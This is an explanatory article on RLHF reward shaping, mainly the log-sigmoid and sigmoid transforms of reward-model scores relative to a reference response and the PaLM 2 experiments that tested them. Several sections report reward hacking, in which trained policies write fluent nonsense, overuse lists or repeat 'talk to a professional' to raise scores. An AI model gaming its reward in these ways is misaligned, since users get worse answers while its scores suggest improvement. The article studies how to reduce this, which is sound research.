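# Sigmoid and log-sigmoid transforms of reward scores relative to a reference response

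## Reward scores, reference responses and the two curves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers begin with a starting model that can already follow instructions, normally because they have fine-tuned it on good example answers. They then collect judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. In the last step, the policy, the language model being trained, generates answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores.

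The raw score, written r(x, y), is the reward model's score for a response y to a prompt x. It has no upper limit, and a policy pushed hard enough to raise it will often produce text that scores very well but that nobody would want to read. Several groups have tried the same fairly simple fix, which is to subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt and put the difference through a curve that flattens out once the response is clearly better than the reference. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of a sigmoid, while *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the sigmoid itself. Because of how reward models get their scores, the subtraction matters just as much as the choice of curve, though the curve gets most of the attention.

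### From preferences to scores

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e^r, so that r can be any number at all, a little algebra turns this into

p(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

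The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance, and one that leads by 4 points has about a 98% chance.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and response together. They then adjust the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) averaged over the data. If the chosen response leads by 2 points the loss on that pair is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13. (The log-sigmoid therefore turns up twice in this subject, here as the loss that trains the reward model and later as a reward for the policy. These are separate uses.)

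The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a tax question scores of 7 and 5, and gives two limericks written for another prompt scores of −1 and −3. In both pairs, the difference of 2 corresponds to a prediction that the first response would win about 88% of the time. Adding 8 to every limerick score would change no prediction and no term of the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt. Preference data therefore cannot determine whether the first limerick should score −1 or 7, so raw scores cannot be meaningfully compared across prompts.

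The offset is harmless until the scores go through a nonlinear transform, but then it matters a great deal, as Wang and colleagues point out. Applying a sigmoid directly to the four raw scores above puts the better tax answer 0.006 ahead of the worse one and the better limerick 0.22 ahead of the worse one, nearly forty times as much for the same gap in quality. The discrepancy comes entirely from the offset, which the data never determined. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the problem, because any constant the reward model adds for that prompt appears in both scores and cancels.

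Doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities, so the fit does determine the scale of the scores, at least to the extent that the reward model's probabilities are accurate. This is why applying a fixed curve like σ to a difference of scores is meaningful.

### The training objective and two algorithms

In the usual set-up the policy does not simply maximise the score. It maximises

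E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The first term is the average raw score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, it is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. A larger coefficient β penalizes the policy more for moving away from the starting model. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, although many pipelines that train reasoning models on automatically checkable answers have dropped it.

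Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant that depends only on the prompt, so the prompt-shift ambiguity doesn't affect this policy either. The solution also shows the trouble with raw scores, since every extra point multiplies a response's relative probability by the same factor, e^(1/β), whether the response was poor or already excellent.

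Language models have too many possible responses for anyone to compute that solution directly, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. Two algorithms recur in work on reward transforms.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a critic alongside the policy. At each token, the critic predicts how much reward the partly written response will still earn. The policy update depends on the advantage, which is roughly how much the outcome exceeded that prediction. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction (20% in Fu and colleagues' runs) in the desired direction since the policy generated the batch, moving it further no longer improves the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced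 the clip because, without a constraint, the objective would produce excessively large updates.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, it samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes the baseline from their scores. In the common form, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Fu and colleagues show that adding a constant to the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every advantage unchanged. So under GRPO, subtracting a reference score affects the advantages only by changing which part of a curve the responses land on.

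### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward model's score without a matching rise in real quality, which may even fall. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on raw scores for one pass through a dataset of general instructions. A user in that dataset asks for an introduction slide, an overview slide and related content for a presentation on VLSI (chip design) in aerospace and defence. The trained policy's reply opens "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and continues in the same style, without providing any slides. The policy also did poorly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of test instructions, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge. After a correction for length, its win rate against its own starting model was 0.1%, compared with the 50% expected of a policy that had learned nothing.

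The failure usually follows a period of real improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from their starting point. The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the policy does get better at producing responses the reward model scores highly, even on new prompts, but the reward model measures the wrong thing.

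Raising β, which penalizes movement away from the starting policy more heavily, did not help much in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A larger KL penalty made the policy settle earlier, but the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was no better than without a penalty, so the effect resembled stopping the run sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

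*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that collecting more preference data helps, but slowly. In its theoretical model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Gains stop once K exceeds something on the order of log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about 2.3 extra nats of divergence (the natural log of 10). The model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, which real responses surely are not. Still, the predicted shape closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If that is roughly right, a developer can't expect to avoid reward hacking with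 more data alone, and it makes sense to look at what the policy gains from a very high score.

### The centred score and the two transforms

Write the centred score as

z = r(x, y) − reference score.

The reference score may be the raw score of an actual response to the same prompt, or an estimate such as a high percentile of the scores of the starting model's responses. The sigmoid transform rewards the policy with σ(z), and the log-sigmoid transform with log σ(z). Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(z) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response would be preferred to the reference. If the reference score is a percentile, the comparison is with a hypothetical response that has that score. Wang and colleagues derive the logarithm from a probabilistic argument about what alignment should aim for.

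Both curves always rise with z, so neither changes the reward model's ranking of responses to a given prompt. They do change how much the policy gains by moving up the ranking, which the slope measures. The sigmoid's slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). By the chain rule, the log-sigmoid's slope is this divided by σ(z), which equals 1 − σ(z). The raw score has a slope of 1 everywhere.

| Centred score z | σ(z) | Slope of σ(z) | log σ(z) | Slope of log σ(z) |
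|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | −2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

For good responses, the two transforms are nearly interchangeable. From z = 4 upwards, their slopes agree to about three decimal places, and an extra point of raw score adds less than a fiftieth of a point to the transformed reward. They differ for bad responses. At z = −4, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.98, so the incentive to improve a bad response is nearly as strong as with the raw score. The sigmoid is as flat there as it is at z = 4. Its slope peaks at 0.25 at z = 0 and falls symmetrically in both directions, so it gives little credit for turning a terrible answer into a merely poor one. The sigmoid is also bounded between 0 and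 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has an upper bound of 0 and no lower bound. Where either curve is very flat, better and worse responses earn almost the same reward, and the policy has little to learn from.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the flattening at the top with two responses, one with a 99% chance of beating the reference and one with a 99.9% chance. A human who already thought the reference was good would hardly care which one they got, and a learned reward model probably can't reliably tell them apart. But with β = 1 and raw scores, the ideal policy multiplies the relative probability of the second response by about 10. With either the log-sigmoid or the plain sigmoid, the factor is about 1.01.

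Flattening the reward can also turn a negligible KL penalty into a real constraint without any change in β. A policy change is beneficial only if it increases the reward by more than β times the increase in divergence. Suppose β = 0.005, the value in Fu and colleagues' experiments, and a change raises the average response from z = 4 to z = 6. With raw scores, the reward rises by 2, enough to offset the penalty on up to 400 nats of extra divergence. With either transform, it rises by about 0.016, enough to offset the penalty on only about 3 nats.

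The log-sigmoid's lack of a lower bound matters when a policy's results are uneven. If one policy always matches the reference (z = 0) and another lands at −4 half the time and at +6 the other half, the erratic policy has the higher average raw score, 1 against 0. Under the sigmoid, the two are almost equal, with the erratic policy at 0.508 and the steady one at 0.500. Under the log-sigmoid, the steady policy does much better, at −0.69 against −2.01, because excellent answers can never score above 0 and so can't offset the large negative scores of bad ones.

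A run's starting point on these curves depends on the reference. If the reference is an ordinary response from the starting model, z begins near 0 on average, where the sigmoid is steepest. Wang and colleagues use the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores by default, so z is below 0 for most early responses, where the log-sigmoid's slope is above one half.

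## The 2024 derivation of the log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid by writing down the policy they wanted training to produce, then solving for the reward that would produce it. Every increasing transform preserves the reward model's ranking of responses, so choosing one requires a further assumption about the goal.

### The target policy

Let G be a yes-or-no variable that equals 1 when a response is good, leaving "good" undefined for the moment. Wang and colleagues want the policy to produce the responses the starting model would give, conditional on their being good. If π0(y | x) is the starting model's probability for response y to prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

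p(y | x, G = 1) = π0(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y) / p(G = 1 | x).

The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. If we draw responses from the starting model until a judge calls one good, that response is a sample from this distribution, though finding it may take many draws.

Wang and colleagues then add a parameter for how hard to push towards good responses:

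π_target(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ).

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and γ is the paper's symbol for the KL coefficient β. At γ = 1, the target is exact conditioning. When 1/γ is a whole number greater than 1, the last factor is the probability that 1/γ independent judges would all call the response good.

Suppose the starting model gives a weak answer 50% of the time, a decent one 30% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time, and that these have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being good. At γ = 1, the target policy gives them about 13%, 39% and 47% of the time. At γ = 0.1, it gives the strong answer 99.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues add the exponent to control the trade-off between reward and divergence, in a form that matches the KL coefficient in the next step. It doesn't follow from the idea of conditioning.

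### Solving for the reward

Call the transformed reward u(x, y). With u in place of the raw score, the KL-penalised objective for a given prompt is

E[u(x, y)] − γ · KL(π ‖ π0),

where π is the policy. The best policy has the same form as with raw scores:

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · e^(u(x, y)/γ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives u = γ log(π*/π0) + γ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

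γ log Z(x) − γ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The target and the optimum are now both π0 multiplied by something, and they agree if

e^(u/γ) = p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by γ gives u(x, y) = log p(G = 1 | x, y). The γ cancels, so the same reward is right at every strength of KL penalty. (Adding a constant that depends only on the prompt would also work, since Z absorbs it.)

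Wang and colleagues cite *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) for the form of the optimum. That paper had already come close to the same argument. In its appendix, e^r is the probability that a response meets some standard. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then with a KL coefficient of 1 the optimum is the starting model conditioned on inoffensiveness. This reading requires r never to exceed 0, because a probability can't exceed 1. Raw scores from preference data have no such limit, so the argument still needed a way to convert them into probabilities.

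### Single labels and pairs

The derivation is simplest for a reward model trained on single responses that people have labelled good or bad. Developers train such a model with the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If the model outputs log-odds, its score is r = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the response is good. Solving for p gives p = σ(r), so the right reward, log p, is log σ(r). This case needs no reference response because the labels fix the zero point of the score, so that r = 0 means a 50% chance of being good.

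Comparisons between pairs of responses, by contrast, leave each prompt's zero point undetermined. There is also no label in the data for "good", only for "better than the other one". Wang and colleagues solve both problems by defining a response as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference might be a stock refusal such as "I am unable to answer that question". The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference directly:

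p(G = 1 | x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

Under Theorem 1, the target policy is optimal for the reward u = log σ(r − r_ref) if good means preferred to the reference, the Bradley-Terry model holds, and training maximises average reward minus γ times the KL divergence. The proof substitutes the formula above into u = log p(G = 1 | x, y). The reference response enters the result only through its score, so a percentile of sampled scores can be used in place of an actual response's score.

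The logarithm also gives a rule for combining reward models. If a response should be both helpful and harmless, and the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response, the probabilities of beating the reference on each property multiply, so the log-sigmoid rewards add. In Wang and colleagues' example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their summed raw scores are equal, but the summed log-sigmoid rewards favour the balanced response, which has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, compared with about 45% for the other.

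### Odds, probabilities and diminishing returns

Under Bradley-Terry, e^z is the odds that a response beats the reference, and σ(z) is the probability. At γ = 1, training on raw scores therefore multiplies π0 by the odds, which have no upper limit, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by the probability, which cannot exceed 1.

This explains the factors of about 10 and 1.01 in Wang and colleagues' example of a 99% and a 99.9% response. The raw-score factor is the ratio of the odds, 999/99, and the log-sigmoid factor is the ratio of the probabilities, 0.999/0.99. The same arithmetic gives the factors for weaker responses.

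| Chance of beating the reference | Factor with raw scores | Factor with log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 1% | 10.1 | 10 |
| 50% → 90% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 99% → 99.9% | 10.1 | 1.01 |

Wang and colleagues think the small factor in the last row is right, because a Bradley-Terry score doesn't necessarily measure how much a response is worth. Their case for diminishing returns depends on the reference being good. If almost any real answer beats it, a passable answer and a superb one both have win probabilities near 100%, and the transform hides a difference users would care about. The win probability also measures how reliably people prefer a response rather than how strongly. A text with one typo fixed might win 99% of comparisons with the uncorrected version, while a much more useful answer in an unfamiliar format might win 70%.

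Setting γ = 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but Wang and colleagues used much smaller values in training. Their settings for helpfulness work out to γ between about 0.02 and 0.14 with the transform, and between about 0.09 and 0.29 with raw scores. They needed smaller values with the transform to reach the same KL divergence. At these values, the ideal policy would favour the 99.9% response over the 99% one by a factor of 1.07 to 1.6 with the transform, and 3,300 to 250 billion with raw scores. The difference between the two is much larger than in the published example, though PPO doesn't reach the ideal policy, so these numbers only indicate which way training pushes the policy.

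A small γ also delays the flattening. An extra point of raw score multiplies a response's relative probability by very roughly e^((1 − σ(z))/γ), which stays large until the chance of losing to the reference falls to about γ. At γ = 0.02, that happens at z ≈ 3.9, where the response already wins 98% of the time. The result at that setting is the starting model conditioned on fifty judges in a row preferring the response, which is a stricter condition than "the starting model, conditioned on being good" suggests.

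Diminishing returns can also be argued for without this probability theory. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how the value of each extra unit of a good falls as someone gets more of it. Their transform is a straight line below a threshold and, in the version they selected, log(r − threshold + 1) above it. Above the threshold, it flattens more gradually than the log-sigmoid and has no upper limit. Four points above the threshold, its slope is 0.2, compared with 0.018 for the log-sigmoid.

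They trained Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, transforming only the harmlessness score. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred this model to one trained on untransformed scores 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the line below the threshold, which they made twice as steep as the raw score. Removing the extra steepness badly hurt helpfulness, because the model began dodging questions. Removing the curve above the threshold changed both results only modestly. The threshold was 0 for every prompt, so the scores still included each prompt's arbitrary offset, and the experiment isn't a clean test of the log-sigmoid. It does suggest that a steep slope for low scores may matter as much as a flat one for high scores.

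### Other goals give other curves

Theorem 1 follows easily once the goal is fixed, so the case for the transform depends mostly on the choice of goal. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) asked which ways of scoring a policy have a basis in preference data. They required that the score rise with the probability of winning a comparison, and that it weight prompts, responses and competitors by how often they occur. Every score that meets these conditions is an average of h(p), where p is the probability of beating a competitor's response and h is any strictly increasing function. If h is the log-odds, h(p) is the raw reward score (up to a constant). If h is the logarithm, it is the log-sigmoid, and if h(p) is p itself, the average is the ordinary win rate. Preference data alone therefore provides no reason to choose the logarithm, which is chosen because the goal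 is a conditioned version of the starting model.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that if Bradley-Terry holds and there is no KL penalty, every h has the same optimum, which is to always give the highest-scoring response. If that response is nonsense, a perfect optimiser with no KL penalty would produce it whichever h is used. The log-sigmoid can therefore reduce reward hacking only by interacting with the KL penalty or by changing how imperfect training proceeds.

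A small change to the goal removes the logarithm altogether. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, consider a policy that should win as often as possible against the starting model, minus a KL penalty. For each response they compute C, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores. The best reward for their goal is C itself. (For a similar reason, the sigmoid proposal of Fu and colleagues, which rewards the preference probability directly, has a different optimum from Wang and colleagues' method.)

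Using log C instead leads to best-of-N, a familiar procedure that draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. To be kept, a response must outscore the other N − 1, so its probability is proportional to π0 · C^(N − 1). This is Wang and colleagues' target with "good" meaning "outscores a random response from the starting model" and γ = 1/(N − 1). Balashankar and colleagues cite earlier findings that best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate at a given KL divergence. If so, even a developer who cares only about win rate would lose little by choosing the logarithm, at least when the reward is built from C.

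The log-sigmoid transform has done less well in actual training runs. Zhang and Ranganath used PPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets, with all three choices of h and four KL coefficients from 0.001 to 1. No choice of h was consistently best. With a Bradley-Terry reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the models trained with the log-sigmoid transform beat their starting model 34% to 49% of the time across the four KL coefficients, compared with 55% to 70% for those trained on raw scores. On the OpenAssistant dataset, the log-sigmoid win rates were 55% to 63%.

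How well a run minimised its training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of h did. The set-up also differed importantly from Wang and colleagues' in using a single fresh sample from the starting model as the reference instead of a high percentile. An unusually good sample would give an ordinary response a large negative log-sigmoid reward. That noise may have hurt the log version in particular, since the raw-score runs dropped the reference term, but Zhang and Ranganath did not isolate its effect. I don't read these runs as refuting the derivation, which concerns the optimum and not whether PPO can find it.

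### When Bradley-Terry fails

In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real judges may not follow this rule, and may even prefer C to A.

Only the last step of the derivation, which introduces the difference of two scores, uses Bradley-Terry. The result u = log p(G = 1 | x, y) holds however people form their preferences. A developer who doubts Bradley-Terry can therefore train a network that reads both responses together and predicts the probability that one beats the other, then take the logarithm of that probability. Zhang and Ranganath included such networks in their runs.

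A developer who keeps the Bradley-Terry reward model gets an approximation of the true preferences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to those preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The estimated chance of beating the reference therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

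Even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, their guarantee covers only pairs that the data can contain. The data may never compare a stock refusal with the kind of answer the policy now writes. A chain of comparisons through other responses can connect the two in principle, because score differences add up along the chain, but a policy that has drifted far from its starting point may write text that no such chain connects to the refusal. The network then extrapolates the probability in Theorem 1.

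Pukdee and colleagues also describe a case in which Bradley-Terry is sure to hold. For each prompt, one source supplies the preferred response and another independently supplies the rejected one. Developers can arrange this by pairing a strong model's outputs with a weak model's. The ideal score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the strong source was than the weak one to write the response. Theorem 1 applies exactly to such data, but "good" then means something closer to "typical of the strong model" than to "useful to the person asking".

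### When the probabilities are wrong

A reward model is calibrated if the responses it gives a 90% chance of winning do win 90% of the time. It can rank responses perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every score difference is twice as large as it should be, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time appears to win 98.8% of the time, and the log-sigmoid flattens too early. If the differences are half as large as they should be, a true 99% win rate appears as 91%, and the curve flattens too late.

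A developer using raw scores can correct this kind of error by changing γ in the same proportion, but changing γ can't fully correct it with the log-sigmoid, because stretching z changes the curve's shape as well as its height. The transform therefore depends more on the accuracy of the reward model's probabilities than ordinary training does.

The benefit of the log-sigmoid transform is that errors near the top matter less. Mistaking a 99% response for a 99.9% one shifts the log-sigmoid reward by only 0.009, compared with 2.3 for the raw score. Near the bottom, mistaking a 1% response for a 0.1% one shifts both by about 2.3. If the reward model wrongly gives an unusual but excellent answer a low score, training will therefore discourage that answer about as strongly as it would with the raw score.

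In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where models pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable constraints, possibly because one small slip can make such an answer wrong. A high benchmark score is thus some evidence that σ(z) has the meaning Theorem 1 assumes, but weaker evidence in those areas. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of poor calibration on fine-tuning to future work.

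Reward hacking involves a cruder error, in which the reward model is confident and wrong. Suppose it gives fluent nonsense a 99.9% chance of beating the reference, and a useful answer 95%. At γ = 1, raw scores multiply the probability of the nonsense relative to the useful answer by about 53, and the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.05. At γ = 0.02, the log-sigmoid's factor grows to about 12. Raw scores give a factor of about 10^19 at γ = 0.09, which is near the bottom of the range Wang and colleagues used for them. Both rewards rank the nonsense first, but the starting model would almost never write it. A factor of 12 leaves it rare, whereas a factor of 10^19 can make it common even if its starting probability is tiny.

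## Training PaLM 2 on log-sigmoid rewards

The calculations so far describe an ideal policy, which PPO only approximates. Wang and colleagues tested the transform in practice by training dozens of language models, some on raw scores and some on log-sigmoid rewards. The experiments date from early 2024 and used models that were small even then, but the results remain the most favourable evidence for the log-sigmoid.

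### The training runs

The data came from Anthropic's public collection of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Each item has the beginning of a conversation, two possible replies from the assistant, and a person's judgement of which reply is better. About 44,000 items concern helpfulness and about 42,000 concern harmlessness. Wang and colleagues split each set in half, training a reward model on one half and keeping the other for reinforcement learning. Both reward models were versions of T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters.

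The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small model in the PaLM 2 family, which Google released in 2023. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies in the helpfulness data and started every run from the resulting model, including the harmlessness runs. They then ran PPO for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32, which they found was enough for convergence. This produced 640,000 replies to roughly 22,000 prompts, or nearly 30 passes through the data, compared with a single pass in Fu and colleagues' main comparison. The learning rates also differ, but Wang and colleagues' policies had enough training for weaknesses in the reward model to show.

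Wang and colleagues evaluated the results with two models that hadn't supplied rewards during training. The first was T5-XXL, a much larger model from the same family as the reward models, which they trained on the same preference data. A reply counted as a win for helpfulness if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting model's replies to that prompt, and as a win for harmlessness if it scored above the 95th. The starting model would therefore win about 15% of the time on helpfulness and 5% on harmlessness, so these win rates aren't comparable with the usual ones, where 50% means no change.

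The second judge was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model trained to follow instructions but not specifically for this task. It was given a prompt with one reply from the trained policy and one from the starting model, and picked the more helpful or more harmless, so with this judge a 50% win rate does mean no change. AI judges often pick whichever answer comes first, so Wang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

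### Why the comparison holds distance fixed

For each reward, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with eight KL penalty strengths for helpfulness and six for harmlessness. They plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model to compare policies that had diverged equally.

As with helpfulness, the transformed runs for harmlessness needed a weaker penalty to cover the same distance. γ ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for raw scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the reward flattens once a reply clearly beats the reference.

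In the earlier example, the starting model gives weak, decent and strong answers, which have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being good. This example shows how misleading it would be to compare runs at the same γ. The table gives the ideal policy in each case.

| Policy | Weak | Decent | Strong | Average chance of being good | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% | 0 |
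| Raw scores, γ = 1 | 2.6% | 13.9% | 83.5% | 82% | 1.01 |
| Log-sigmoid, γ = 1 | 13.2% | 39.5% | 47.4% | 64% | 0.34 |
| Log-sigmoid, γ = 0.33 | 0.3% | 20.1% | 79.6% | 82% | 1.01 |

At γ = 1, the log-sigmoid looks much worse, but only because the policy has hardly moved. With a flawed reward model, comparing at the same γ could easily favor the log-sigmoid instead, because a policy that has hardly moved has had little chance to hack the reward. A developer could get the same protection from raw scores by raising γ or stopping early. Comparing policies that have moved the same distance rules out the possibility that the log-sigmoid does better only because its policy moved less.

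At a distance of 1.01, the two rewards give the same average quality in this example, but the log-sigmoid policy produces fewer weak answers and slightly fewer strong ones. The example covers only one prompt and assumes that the reward model is exactly right. If the transform does better than raw scores at equal distance in real training, the advantage probably comes from something the example leaves out, such as errors in the reward model or how training divides effort among prompts.

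### Win rates, scores and shortcuts

The runs trained on transformed rewards had higher win rates than the runs trained on raw scores for both properties, with both judges, at every KL distance. Wang and colleagues publish these results as graphs without a table of win rates, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

The T5-XXL test for helpfulness probably overstates the transform's benefit a little. Its threshold, the 85th percentile of the starting model's replies, is also the reference used to train the transformed runs, although a different reward model does the scoring. A policy that learns to exceed this threshold reliably will do well on the test even if it rarely writes an outstanding reply. However, Wang and colleagues say the results hold at other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 judge, which compared replies with random samples from the starting model, gave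 the same ordering.

Wang and colleagues also compared the score distributions of pairs of policies with about the same KL divergence from the starting model, about 18 for helpfulness and about 7 for harmlessness. A divergence of 18 is large, meaning that a typical reply is about 66 million times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model. Both policies in a pair answered the same prompts, and the T5-base reward model scored the answers relative to the starting model's median. The scores of the policy trained on transformed rewards were more tightly clustered, with fewer very high and very low values, and the same pattern appeared at other divergences.

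Wang and colleagues interpret the absence of high scores as a sign of less reward hacking, and the absence of low scores as a sign of less underfitting, meaning fewer prompts on which training failed to improve the answer. The underfitting interpretation is fairly safe, but the reward hacking interpretation needs more support, because a reward that flattens at the top will produce fewer very high scores whether or not they are deserved.

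An analysis in their appendix provides some of that support. They sorted replies into bins by T5-base score and checked the T5-XXL scores in each bin. If high T5-base scores reflected real quality, the T5-XXL scores should rise with them. Under raw-score training the two scores diverged, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. The transform reduced the gap, most obviously among the highest-scoring replies.

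The most concrete evidence is that two shortcuts, habits that raise the reward without making answers better, were common after training on raw scores and much less common after training with the transform. The first is formatting answers as lists. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had already observed that training on raw helpfulness scores tends to produce this. The second appeared in harmlessness training, where Wang and colleagues noticed that policies far from the starting model gave nearly the same reply to different questions. They grouped the replies of a raw-score policy at a divergence of about 14 by topic and found that the dominant theme was telling the user to talk to a professional. They then counted replies containing any of seven words: therapist, professional, doctor, psychologist, counselor, lawyer and police.

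These counts are crude, since a list is sometimes the best format and advice to see a doctor is sometimes right. A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues found the harmlessness shortcut by searching the output of a policy trained on raw scores. They describe no similar search of the policies trained on transformed scores, which might have learned other shortcuts. The counts therefore show that the transform suppressed two known shortcuts, but not how many others it suppressed or introduced.

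### Helpful and harmless at once

A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless usually adds the two raw scores, perhaps with weights. A high score on one property can then make up for a low score on the other. The two responses in Wang and colleagues' earlier example show how large this effect can be.

Raw scores, measured from the reference, are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. The balanced response, with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, has combined odds of 9 × 9 = 81. The other, with chances of 45% and 99%, also has combined odds of about 0.82 × 99 = 81. Their raw sums are therefore equal, and training on them doesn't favour the balanced response, whatever γ is. Adding log-sigmoid rewards multiplies the probabilities instead, giving 0.81 and about 0.45, so at γ = 1 the ideal policy raises the balanced response's probability relative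 to the other's by a factor of about 1.8. At γ = 0.11, the largest value Wang and colleagues used when training on both properties with the transform, the factor is about 280.

The sum of log-sigmoids therefore acts as a logical AND. Suppose a response has only a 1% chance of beating the reference on harmlessness. With raw sums, it can still tie with the balanced response if its odds of beating the reference on helpfulness are about 8,000 to 1, and a reward model with no upper limit on its scores might well produce a score that high. With log-sigmoids, its chance of beating the reference on both can't exceed 1%, however helpful it seems.

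Wang and colleagues compared the plain sum of the two log-sigmoid rewards with a weighted average of the raw scores. They tried nine weightings and reported the best, which gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6 in the PPO runs. All the prompts came from the helpfulness data, because the two goals conflict and Anthropic's researchers had earlier needed extra helpfulness prompts to keep them balanced. A reply counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on both properties.

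The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. The gap was largest at large distances, where the raw-score policies got worse as they moved further. Wang and colleagues found that combining raw scores led to worse reward hacking than training on one score alone. Training pushed the harmlessness score very high even though it had the smaller weight, and kept the helpfulness score up by also exploiting the helpfulness reward model more heavily.

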